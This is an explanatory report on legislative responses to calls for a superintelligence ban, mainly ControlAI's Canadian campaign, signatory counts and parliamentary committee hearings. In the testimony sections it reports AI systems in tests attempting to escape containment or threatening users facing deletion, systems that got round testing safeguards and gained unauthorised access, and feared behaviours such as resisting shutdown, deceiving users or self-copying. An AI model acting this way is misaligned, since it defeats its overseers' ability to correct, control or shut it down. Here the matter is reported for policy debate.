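# How legislators in continental Europe, Canada and Australia answered appeals to prohibit superintelligence

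## What legislators were asked to sign, and by whom

Superintelligence means AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since 2023, and mainly since October 2025, campaign groups have asked legislators to endorse the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or the demand that governments prohibit superintelligence. Some legislators signed in the European Parliament and the national parliaments of continental Europe, Canada and Australia. Others pointed to existing law or backed narrower limits, and most gave no public answer. Uptake, the number of legislators who publicly endorsed an appeal as a share of those asked or of all seats, was low everywhere, though higher in Canada.

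The appeals make roughly the argument that García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, puts to British parliamentarians. Developers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and can learn little about how a system works by inspecting it. Companies are also making these systems more autonomous, so that they complete tasks with little human instruction. Such a system could adopt a strategy its developers never intended, without being conscious or evil. If it were also far more capable than people, they might be unable to direct, correct or shut it down, which campaigners call loss of control. The worst outcome they fear is human extinction. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, raised that possibility before a Canadian Senate committee, and told a Canadian House of Commons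 committee that superintelligence could overpower even the country's national security apparatus.

### The texts

The oldest and shortest of the appeals is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. Signatories agree only that the risk deserves that priority. The statement contains no policy demand, such as a law, a treaty or a pause, which probably helps to explain who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

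Few of the statement's signatories were politicians. One was Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment with figures to May 2026, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign in late 2024. The statement has mattered to legislators mostly because campaigners bring it to meetings.

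The demand for a ban came later, on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

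A legislator who signs the statement commits to much more than Lieu did, but the commitment is less definite than it looks. The text does not specify whether national laws or a treaty should impose the prohibition, who would judge that scientists agree, or whether a poll, a vote or something else would establish public support. The threshold for superintelligence also differs slightly between documents. The statement's preamble describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's release for the launch, refers to outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference is harmless in an open letter, but anyone drafting a statute would have to resolve it.

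A signatory also does not have to believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The preamble lists extinction last, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost dignity and national security risks, and the operative sentence does not mention it. A member of parliament who worries only about jobs could sign in good conscience.

Supporters and reporters have disagreed about what to call the demand. Bloomberg's headline called it a ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, rejected both words "in the usual sense" in a comment that Hardin quotes. He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description is milder than the text, which starts with a prohibition and makes lifting it depend on public consent as well as safety. The accurate term is "conditional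 prohibition". A pause or moratorium, by contrast, is a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI, and it can apply to systems well short of superintelligence.

Anyone can sign the appeal, so a legislator who does is one of tens of thousands of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports the early count.

ControlAI wrote texts only for legislators, one country at a time. The non-profit had fewer than 15 staff in the period to January 2026, and its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, describes its purpose as preventing the development of superintelligence. It began systematically briefing lawmakers in the United Kingdom in November 2024, then began work in Canada and Germany. Miotti (2026) reported that ControlAI had one member of staff in each of those two countries and had briefed more than 100 lawmakers across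 them by March 2026.

These national campaign statements differ in their demands. British signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* ask their government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but do not ask for a ban. They themselves assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but mention extinction only as something that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have warned about. Signatories of the Canadian version go further and seek an internationally negotiated prohibition. British and Canadian signatures therefore support different policies and should not be added together.

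The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* looks like a hasty copy of the Canadian one. In April 2026 it referred to protecting Germans but then stated that "Canada should negotiate" the ban, and it invited members of the House of Lords to add their names.

PauseAI is a protest and advocacy movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. Its demand is the most detailed of the four. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, for which the proposal suggests one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A stricter rule would apply to general systems more powerful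 than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023. Developers could train those only if they could guarantee safety. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters;
- more than 10^25 elementary calculations in training;
- capabilities that its developers could expect to exceed those of GPT-4.

Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

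A later version from PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems". The 2024 proposal, however, allows that the problem of controlling such systems may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train them. In Germany the movement has moved from a pause to a ban. In January 2026 it entered PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) (International agreement for the safe and controllable development of advanced AI systems) in the Bundestag's lobby register. The entry proposes prohibiting superintelligence under international law, with the same two conditions as the October 2025 statement. It adds the agency, the technical thresholds and the inspections, and asks Germany to press for these measures in the European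 Union and the United Nations.

### How the request reaches a legislator

ControlAI has described its method in more detail than the other groups have, and lgonza lists the stages as cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. Most of what follows comes from ControlAI's staff or from sympathisers. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, wrote the assessment and declare the conflict of interest.

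The appeal begins with an email to a legislator who has usually never heard of the organisation. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but found this slow and switched to sending cold emails. If nobody answered, she kept writing. She reports that nobody was angry and that some thanked her.

A legislator who agrees gets a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two members of staff. García Martínez advises against telling a parliamentarian outright that AI poses an extinction risk, because the burden of proof then falls on an unknown campaigner. She quotes the 2023 statement instead and hands over the list of signatories. Once the legislator has taken in the names, she explains how developers train AI systems and why they might lose control of them. She then presents polls and press cuttings as evidence that constituents care. When some listeners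 object that company heads talk up the danger to attract investment, she replies that Hinton and Bengio give the same warning, as do employees who risked losing valuable shares by speaking out.

She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. Members of the House of Commons had three to five staff, who were largely busy with constituency work. For many of the parliamentarians, the briefing was probably the fullest account of the subject they had been given, and it came from one side. That does not make the account wrong, but a signature given after such a meeting is evidence that the case persuades people who hear it from its advocates, which is weaker than support from people who have heard both sides.

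At the end of the meeting, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to endorse the campaign statement by name, and often to introduce it to a colleague. About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 agreed to endorse the statement. ControlAI then publishes their names. On its Canadian page, it invites members of parliament and senators to have their "name and face" appear as supporters, and it groups the portraits with party labels so that hesitant members can see which colleagues have already endorsed the statement.

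Constituents also press legislators. ControlAI's website has a tool that finds a visitor's representative and helps the visitor send a message in a minute or two. By Miotti's count, over 30,000 people had sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers by January 2026. The effect seems to have been small, since lgonza credits emails from British subscribers with perhaps five to ten of the 125 signatures that ControlAI had gathered in the United Kingdom by May 2026. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, an online guide, directs constituents in Germany to ControlAI's tool and to Abgeordnetenwatch, a website where anyone can put a public question to a member of the Bundestag or the European Parliament. Any reply is also public, so the site can show where a member stands even if that member never signs anything.

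### What a signature does

Legislators who sign an appeal take a public position, but they do not cast a vote or introduce a bill, and the signature binds neither them nor their party. Sometimes one member declares support on behalf of all of a party's members, as happened in Canada. Such an endorsement shows where the party stands, but it is weaker evidence of any single member's view than an individual signature.

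Most of the people who signed the British campaign statement did not put their names to either of two related legislative proposals. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, and a cross-party group of colleagues tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. As lgonza describes it, the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It was a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

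Signing still carries some political risk. lgonza considers ControlAI's request one of the more demanding in British parliamentary campaigning, well above joining a caucus, because it ties a politician by name to a controversial claim on a technical subject. This is plausible, although friends of the campaign have an interest in rating its signatures highly. García Martínez recalls people telling her at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

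Later accounts also tend to differ on what signatories agreed to. García Martínez describes the British supporters as acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for targeted regulation. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, presents the same campaign as one for official recognition of a security threat. Neither description is false, but establishing what a legislator endorsed requires reading the text they signed.

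Legislators have answered the appeals in four ways. Some have signed them. Others accept that advanced AI carries grave risks but prefer to rely on existing law, which in the European Union means mainly the AI Act and its rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A third group supports red lines, which are international bans on specific uses or behaviours of AI and are narrower than a ban on superintelligence. The rest have declined or stayed silent.

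Refusal and silence are grouped together because outsiders can seldom tell them apart. In García Martínez's experience, parliamentarians are polite and do not tell a visitor that they think an idea is stupid. She also warns against treating an unanswered email as a lack of interest, since it may have been missed in a crowded inbox.

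## Canadian legislators who backed a prohibition

Canada's parliament has produced more signatures than Australia's or any in continental Europe. ControlAI launched its Canadian campaign statement around the start of June 2026. Soon afterwards, abramdemski, an AI safety researcher who supports the campaign, wrote online that 33 politicians from across party lines backed it. That is about 7 per cent of the 448 seats in the two chambers of the Canadian Parliament. The count appears to be correct, but about two-thirds of the 33 come from a single party endorsement, by the Bloc Québécois.

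### The statement, clause by clause

In the first of the statement's six sentences, ControlAI defines superintelligent AI by three things it could do: compromise national security without human direction, escape people's oversight, and "upend international stability". This definition is based on consequences, whereas most, including the one in the October 2025 statement, are based on ability.

This definition makes it easier for legislators to agree, because an MP needs no view on what intelligence is, or whether a machine can have it, to accept that nobody should build something able to compromise national security by itself. ControlAI concedes that many AI systems are benign but asserts that superintelligent AI is not. That is almost true by definition, because a system that stayed under human oversight and threatened no country would not count as superintelligent, however far it outperformed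 people. Critics and campaigners mainly disagree about whether AI much more capable than humans would escape human control, and a signatory can accept the definition without having settled that.

The definition would be less convenient for anyone drafting a treaty. A ban on development has to apply before a system exists, when it is hard to establish what the system could do to international stability. The definition also leaves open how serious an escape from oversight would have to be. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Canada and 19 other countries declared that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Those systems escaped oversight in some sense, though few people would call them superintelligent. ControlAI joins its three effects with "and", so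 presumably a system has to be capable of all of them.

Signatories of the Canadian statement assert only that experts and company heads have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", just as the British statement attributes its mention of extinction to others. ControlAI is probably paraphrasing the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, but its wording is stronger than the original, which did not claim that the two risks were equally large. Someone who thought extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war, but far more neglected, could have signed the 2023 statement and might hesitate to sign the Canadian one.

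Some people with experience of nuclear policy take the comparison seriously. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, a former British defence secretary recalls having long believed that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity, and argues for prohibiting superintelligence. The comparison also lets ControlAI avoid putting a number on the risk. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, dismissed talk of a 10 per cent chance of extinction as a gut feeling passed off as a measurement, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The phrase "on par with nuclear war" avoids that objection because it is vaguer, which also makes it harder to check.

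The nuclear comparison serves mainly as a precedent, since rival governments have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while trusting each other very little. abramdemski thinks politics has worked reasonably well on nuclear weapons and on damage to the ozone layer, but grants that AI differs in important respects. One difference is that the nuclear treaties left the major powers with nuclear weapons, while the Canadian statement seeks an agreement under which no country would have superintelligence.

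Several developers are competing to build superintelligence, and ControlAI wants Canada to make protecting Canadians from it, "at home and abroad", a national security priority. A law confined to Canada would not reach the leading developers, most of which are American, so ControlAI also wants Canada to negotiate a ban on developing superintelligence with other countries, under a "trust but verify" regime.

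The Canadian text is stricter on paper than the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because it contains no condition for lifting the ban. But it sets no deadline, names no negotiating partners and includes no request for a domestic law in the meantime, so a government that opened talks and got nowhere could claim to have complied.

### What inspectors would have to check

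Ronald Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "Trust, but verify" to Mikhail Gorbachev. He did so in 1987, when they signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspectors could count the missiles because they were large.

There is no superintelligence to count until somebody has built it, and the campaign argues that would be too late. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that once developers have an AI good enough to make better AIs, each version can help to produce the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Leahy warned that it may be too late to intervene once it starts. He therefore wants the agreement to restrict and monitor the precursors of superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement.

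That would give inspectors a harder job than Reagan's had, because they would be checking that nobody was doing a certain kind of research rather than that nobody owned a certain kind of machine. PauseAI's proposed treaty relies on the physical traces that large training runs leave. But a data centre training a forbidden system looks the same from outside as one training a permitted system, and ControlAI wants permitted work to continue. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes AI in general as vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness, and would leave it alone.

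Inspectors would therefore need to know what the computers were running and why. They would probably need access to code, records of training runs and staff, all of which companies guard closely. Governments would guard them even more closely where the work was military, and Miotti's exemption covers defence.

Recursive self-improvement is hard to define and detect. It could range from a programmer using an AI system to help write its successor to an AI system writing its successor while a programmer watches. Negotiators would have to pick a point in that range and find a way to measure it from outside the company. They would also need to guess how quickly a developer could get from a permitted system to a forbidden one. Annual inspections could be enough if that took several years, but only continuous monitoring would catch it if it took a few weeks.

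Countries that stay out of a prohibition are another problem. Miotti suggests starting with bilateral agreements, and wants the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence everywhere. ControlAI similarly presents its aim in Canada as an international coalition. A coalition can begin before every government joins, but inspections of its members can't show what non-members are doing. The most important non-member might be the United States. Karadeglija reported that Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

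On the same day, Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the 20-country declaration, which proposes exploring an international institution that could "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would provide some of the mechanisms that ControlAI wants, but not the ban on superintelligence.

A prohibition might still be verifiable despite these difficulties. Governments usually settle the details of inspection during negotiations, and the Canadian signatories endorsed a negotiation, so it would be unfair to expect a finished design from them. But much of the statement's appeal comes from the word "verify", which suggests that Canada would not have to rely on its rivals' good faith. How far Canada could avoid relying on it depends on work that the signatories left to others.

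### The names

On 3 June 2026, ControlAI's list had 13 entries. Eight were individual MPs, four were senators, and one was Martin Champoux, who endorsed the statement on behalf of the Bloc's MPs.

Three of the individual MPs, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, were from the governing Liberal Party. Sgro had been minister for immigration, Wilkinson for natural resources and Guilbeault for the environment. None was in the cabinet at the launch, so they no longer had to defend the government's policy. The largest group of individual MPs was the four Conservatives, William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay signed as an independent.

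Of the four senators, Colin Deacon belonged to the Canadian Senators Group, Tony Loffreda and Kim Pate to the Independent Senators Group, and Mary Jane McCallum to the Conservatives. The first two groups are not parties and do not tell their members how to vote. Canadian senators are also appointed and keep their seats until they turn 75, so they risk less than MPs do by putting their names to an unusual cause.

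Neither Carney nor Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had signed, nor had any other sitting minister. No party leader had signed by name, although Champoux spoke for a group of MPs that includes the Bloc's leader. No New Democrats or Greens were on the list.

The list grew by three senators in the following fortnight. By 19 June, AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, an entry on an unofficial website, also named Paulette Senior, Judy A. White and Jim Quinn. It still included every legislator on the earlier list, so there is no sign that anyone had withdrawn. Geoffrey Hinton had joined the expert endorsers.

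Senior is probably the best informed of the newcomers. She chairs the Senate of Canada's human rights committee, which had opened a study of how AI affects human rights and economic security, with a focus on work and marginalised groups. ControlAI has testified before the committee.

### Reasons for signing

ControlAI lists the politicians but quotes only the experts who endorsed the statement, so it doesn't include any politician's reasons for signing. The experts' remarks and the campaigners' arguments make up the case that legislators heard.

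Drawing on what companies admit, Stuart Russell argues that they are investing trillions of dollars in something they do not know how to control and that has a good chance of causing human extinction. He asks what governments are for if they allow this for the sake of somebody's profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the danger is that nobody knows how to keep control of an AI vastly more capable than humans. Both assume that the companies could build superintelligence. A legislator who doubts that it is possible would not be persuaded, but would also lose little by banning it.

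David Krueger, an assistant professor at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has an argument for legislators who would prefer to regulate. He wants rules that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers, he claims, could not currently comply with any effective rule of that kind, because they do not understand what they are building. If he is right, the choice between regulation and prohibition is smaller than it looks. A regulator who demanded ordinary evidence of safety would have to refuse permission to everyone, and a ban would simply announce the refusal in advance. I think this is the most persuasive point that any of the endorsers makes,

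 though it depends on how much risk counts as acceptable and on how long the developers' ignorance lasts. A legislator who expected them to understand their systems within a few years could reasonably write the safety standard and let companies try to meet it.

Leahy told the committee of the House of Commons of Canada that leading scientists thought superintelligence possible by 2030 or sooner. Treaties often take years to negotiate, so on that estimate a government that waited for proof of danger would start too late. Miotti goes too far when he adds that slowing development would do nothing about the threat because companies would still reach superintelligence. Even a campaigner for a ban should welcome a delay if researchers are making any progress on controlling AI, because it would give them more time.

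abramdemski gives a reason that may come more naturally to elected politicians. Having once been ambivalent about government intervention, because politics can make things worse, abramdemski now holds that superintelligence would affect the whole human species and that the democratic process should therefore have a say in whether and how anyone develops it. The argument works even if extinction is unlikely. It supports a public decision, however, and a public decision could turn out to be permission.

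In a parliamentary exchange republished on openparliament.ca, Bloc member Maxime Blanchette-Joncas repeated back to a witness that no mechanism currently existed to regulate artificial superintelligence, and that specialised AI was a different matter. He was confirming what he had heard rather than announcing a position. Still, legislators are used to filling gaps in the law, and this gap gives them a reason to sign an appeal for prohibition that does not require confidence in any forecast.

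### How the total reaches 33

Twelve of the 33 supporters had signed individually by 3 June, which leaves 21 for the Bloc. The party won 22 seats in the general election of April 2025, but one of those MPs, Savard-Tremblay, has since become an independent and signed for himself. The total of 33 therefore almost certainly includes every remaining Bloc MP. Adding the three senators who signed later would bring it to 36.

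| Supporters | ControlAI, 3 June 2026 | AI Governance Tracker, 19 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal MPs | 3 | 3 |
| Conservative MPs | 4 | 4 |
| Independent MP | 1 | 1 |
| Bloc Québécois MPs, through Champoux (inferred) | 21 | 21 |
| Senators | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 36 |

The Bloc's decision raises the number of MPs supporting the statement from eight to 29, or from 2.3 to 8.5 per cent of the 343 seats in the House of Commons. The Bloc has no senators. Support in the 105-seat Senate rose in June from just under 4 per cent to just under 7 per cent.

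Champoux was in a position to speak for his colleagues. His official House of Commons of Canada profile, *Martin Champoux*, listed him in September 2025 as chair of the Bloc's caucus, to which all its MPs belong. ControlAI's list does not show whether those MPs voted on the statement, discussed it or left it to their leadership. A party's endorsement is more useful than scattered signatures because the party can deliver 21 votes together in the House, but it is also more fragile because the party could withdraw all 21 names in a single decision.

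The Bloc is an unusual supporter of this statement because it seeks independence for Quebec, while the statement is about protecting Canadians and asks Canada to lead a negotiation. The party runs candidates only in Quebec, so it cannot form a federal government and will never have to conduct the negotiation itself. Godin, Guilbeault and Savard-Tremblay also represent Quebec, so the province accounts for 24 of the 29 supportive MPs. Quebec is home to Mila and Yoshua Bengio, which may have made its politicians more receptive, but the pattern is weak evidence of that because one party decision accounts for 21 of the 24.

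These signatures followed a briefing campaign by ControlAI, which by its own count briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who previously worked on AI safety with Bengio at Mila, leads the work and briefed 34 of them in February 2026 alone.

Even if all 12 of the early individual signatories had attended a briefing, they would make up at most one in ten of the legislators briefed. In Britain, García Martínez persuaded about one in three, though with a milder statement. Counting every Bloc MP would raise the Canadian rate to roughly one in four, but ControlAI does not break its briefings down by party, so it is unclear how many of those MPs met Buteau. Some of the people he briefed may still have been deciding in June.

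Those who did meet Buteau probably understood that the subject was extinction. abramdemski, who talks to him regularly, says he always focuses on that risk and has made a point of persuading a politician not to confuse it with other AI concerns. This account comes from a supporter and covers only Buteau's own meetings, though abramdemski also describes him as by far the main person behind the Canadian campaign.

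## What Canadian committees heard and how the government answered

Buteau's briefings were private, but ControlAI and other groups also argued their case before parliamentary committees, which publish transcripts. Most legislators who spoke at these hearings took the danger seriously. Very few took up the demand for a prohibition, and the one who pressed it hardest belonged to the Bloc Québécois. The government has concentrated on spreading the use of AI and on harms that existing systems cause.

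### The ethics committee

Connor Leahy, who at the time ran the AI safety company Conjecture and advised ControlAI, testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 1 December 2025 (*Evidence*, 2025). He asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil.

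Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's chief technology officer and a co-founder of ControlAI, argued that a ban on superintelligence would be in each country's interest. No country could control a superintelligence, he said, so a country that banned it at home would give up nothing of value even if its rivals did not follow. But he wanted international agreements to restrict its precursors. Data centres are economically useful and hacking tools have military uses, so a country that restricted them on its own would lose those benefits while others advanced.

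Two Conservatives questioned this argument. Gabriel Hardy asked whether Canada would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not, and the chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to reply. Michael Barrett later asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of the treaty. Alfour answered that if Russia built a superintelligence, everyone, including Russia, would lose. He conceded that until somebody built one, countries were in a real race and had a lot to gain from stronger systems they could still control.

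The concession matters because the treaty would have to cover the precursors, and Barrett's worry about rivals is justified for those systems. The witnesses said that developers probably would not recognise the first superintelligent system until some time after they had built it, and that the set of precursors would keep changing. They wanted governments to prevent research programmes aimed at superintelligence, limit the open release of models and require a stop button in every data centre. They expected more measures to be needed as superintelligence became easier to build.

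The Liberals mostly asked what Canada could do with the institutions it had. Linda Lapointe, who found the testimony "very disturbing", asked about the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 to test advanced systems. Leslie Church asked how to improve its work. Alfour replied that the institute observes but does not constrain anybody, and that someone should have the authority to do so. Abdelhaq Sari agreed with the witnesses about the risk but asked whether by "halt" they meant halting the development of these technologies or their use, since foreign companies develop most of the systems Canadians rely on. He was told that people should keep using today's AI and that only the development of superintelligence had to stop. Sari said he hoped for an international agreement but was not very optimistic.

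Jacob Mantle, a Conservative, used the testimony to challenge the government. He asked whether the existing national strategy, which listed commercialisation as its first priority, ahead of standards, should reverse that order. He also quoted Evan Solomon, who had said in one of his first speeches as AI minister that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". One witness replied that deregulating Ponzi schemes is also very profitable in the short term.

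Luc Thériault of the Bloc called AI "a monster in the making" and asked about a rival proposal for an "off-switch". A week earlier, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had told members that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible. He wanted governments instead to build the technical and legal means to order one later. Leahy and Alfour's side saw value in this but objected that it would be unsafe to wait until a superintelligence appeared before using the off-switch.

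In the second hour the committee heard a different view from Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who advises companies on AI risk. She said that leading researchers were divided about where AI was heading and that Canada should follow Britain and Singapore, which rely on guidance and on each sector's regulators. Sari asked whether superintelligence would still be developed under that approach. She agreed that it "doesn't necessarily stop the development of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks). Her frank answer is useful because people often present regulating AI's uses as the moderate alternative to a ban. That approach may well be better policy, but Piovesan did not claim that it would deal with the problem Leahy had described.

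### A treaty for when the crisis comes

On 26 January 2026 the same committee questioned Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), he recommended that the cabinet treat smarter-than-human AI as the biggest threat to Canadians' safety, and that Canada lead global talks, strengthen its own defences and hold public hearings across the country.

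Tessari L'Allié's treaty differed from Leahy's in its timing. Canada would lay the groundwork now for an agreement that the United States and China "might sign when the crisis hits". This is more plausible than both countries accepting a prohibition in the next year or two. But it depends on a crisis bad enough to frighten both governments and mild enough to leave them in control, and the December witnesses had given the committee reasons to doubt that such a warning would come.

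Thériault wanted to go further than the witness. If developers understood so little of how their systems worked, he asked, "why not focus on negotiating a global ban?" Tessari L'Allié replied that if companies in Montreal were building a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them, the government would send in the police. Thériault then asked whether a global agreement could quickly become a global ban. Tessari L'Allié said yes, and added that it could at least provide a break. The Bloc endorsed ControlAI's statement about four months later. Thériault's questions are evidence that at least one of its members already liked the idea of a ban.

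The other members spent most of their time on more immediate harms. Barrett asked what evidence justified urgent intervention and how Parliament could avoid making policy out of fear. He then described sexual deepfakes of children and chatbots that counsel vulnerable people to kill themselves, and said these "very real and serious challenges" might have to come first. Michael Cooper, also a Conservative, used his five minutes to discuss teenagers and chatbots, including an American bill to ban AI companions for minors. Hardy said that people who picture *The Terminator* tend to think the danger is unlikely, then turned to unemployment, food banks and the drinking water that data centres consume.

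On the Liberal side, Sari doubted that government could control how the technology evolves and asked about digital sovereignty, meaning Canada's ability to run its own AI and data centres. Church asked about labels for AI-generated content and a legal duty of care for platforms. She also asked which capabilities the witness would prohibit, and he gave what was in effect a list of red lines: systems that refuse to be shut off, deceive their users, copy themselves to other servers or modify themselves without notice. Gurbux Saini, another Liberal, asked what the rest of the world could do to save humanity if the United States, China and Russia cared only about supremacy. Saini's time had run out, so Tessari L'Allié replied in two sentences that those countries were vulnerable too.

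It would be unfair to call all of this evasion, because a member of a Canadian committee can act on deepfakes in the current session but cannot bind the United States and China to a treaty. Tessari L'Allié also made the shift easier by recommending a ban on deepfakes himself and saying that his organisation was not openly calling for much new regulation, since a good rule for today's AI might be out of date within a month.

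### The Senate's transport and communications committee

Leahy testified again on 15 April 2026, by then as ControlAI's US director. The Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) shows that his third recommendation was now for the government to monitor the threat of superintelligence closely and prepare detailed scenarios and doctrines for it, as it does for other major security issues. He had previously recommended that Canada prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil.

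Under questioning, Leahy went further than his list, which a cautious senator could have supported. He said that attempting to build superintelligence should be illegal, that countries should use sanctions or other means against those who refused to comply, and that they should reserve a right of self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, appeared beside him and ranked the priorities differently. She put privacy law first, because AI depends on data, then cybersecurity, then laws requiring companies to manage the risks of what they sell. A developer would have to assess its system, monitor it, act on problems and report to an oversight body. Because legislation takes time, she wanted the government to agree on codes of practice with industry in the meantime.

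Laidlaw did not think risk management would be enough for every danger. It "assumes we're okay with a certain error rate", she told the senators, and she cited the threats Leahy had described as a reason to have "no-go zones" as well. She did not specify what they should contain. The accepted error rate is the weak point in treating superintelligence as one more risk for companies to manage. Regulators can tolerate a small failure rate in most products because society survives the failures and learns from them, but a failure that caused extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Laidlaw disagreed with Leahy mainly about diplomacy. She did not expect universal cooperation among governments and preferred compatible laws among like-minded countries.

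The senators were alarmed. Dawn Arnold called the evidence "somewhat panic-inducing", Laidlaw said Leahy was terrifying her too, and the chair, Larry Smith, joked that he needed a blood pressure pill. Donna Dasko asked what would motivate a system that had no human wish for power or wealth, and how it could gain political control in a democracy. Leahy admitted that nobody knows why AI systems make many of their decisions, but said that in tests some had tried to escape containment or had threatened users who were about to delete them. On the question about democracy, he asked her to imagine every citizen with a personal KGB agent assigned to persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

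Duncan Wilson doubted that a ban would hold. He said that if Canada's partners agreed to one, the work would move to more reckless countries, "like squeezing Jell-O". Paula Simons was the only senator to reject the premise openly. She said that she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and instead asked Laidlaw about children's use of chatbots and about copyright. Chantal Petitclerc applied the phrase "science fiction" to Geoffrey Hinton's proposed remedy, that developers give AI a maternal instinct, and Leahy agreed with her.

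Leahy said that experts widely expected superintelligence within two to five years and that few thought it was more than ten years away. No senator challenged this timetable. Piovesan had told the ethics committee in December that superintelligence might be "decades away or less".

When Arnold asked whether anyone in the world was acting on this, Leahy cited the parliamentarians who support ControlAI in Britain and said the main obstacle was that most people had never heard of the problem. Arnold replied that governments already faced many complex issues and that AI was being sold to them as a saviour for those as well. Her reply suggests another obstacle, because a minister who believes AI will solve those issues could fully understand Leahy and still refuse to act.

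Five days later The Wire Report, a telecommunications trade publication, reported a Senate witness's call for a ban, presumably Leahy's. *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) mentioned extinction in its opening sentence but not in its headline.

None of the ten senators present had joined ControlAI's list by 19 June, nor had any of the Liberals or Conservatives who questioned witnesses at the two ethics hearings. Only about one in 15 senators and a smaller share of Liberal and Conservative MPs had signed by then, so this is roughly what one would expect if the testimony had made no difference.

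### No statute to point to

Dasko also asked Laidlaw whether Canada had any laws on AI. "We are somewhere," Laidlaw said. "Isn't that a terrible answer?" Canada has an outdated privacy law and other statutes that touch on AI, but none that specifically regulates it.

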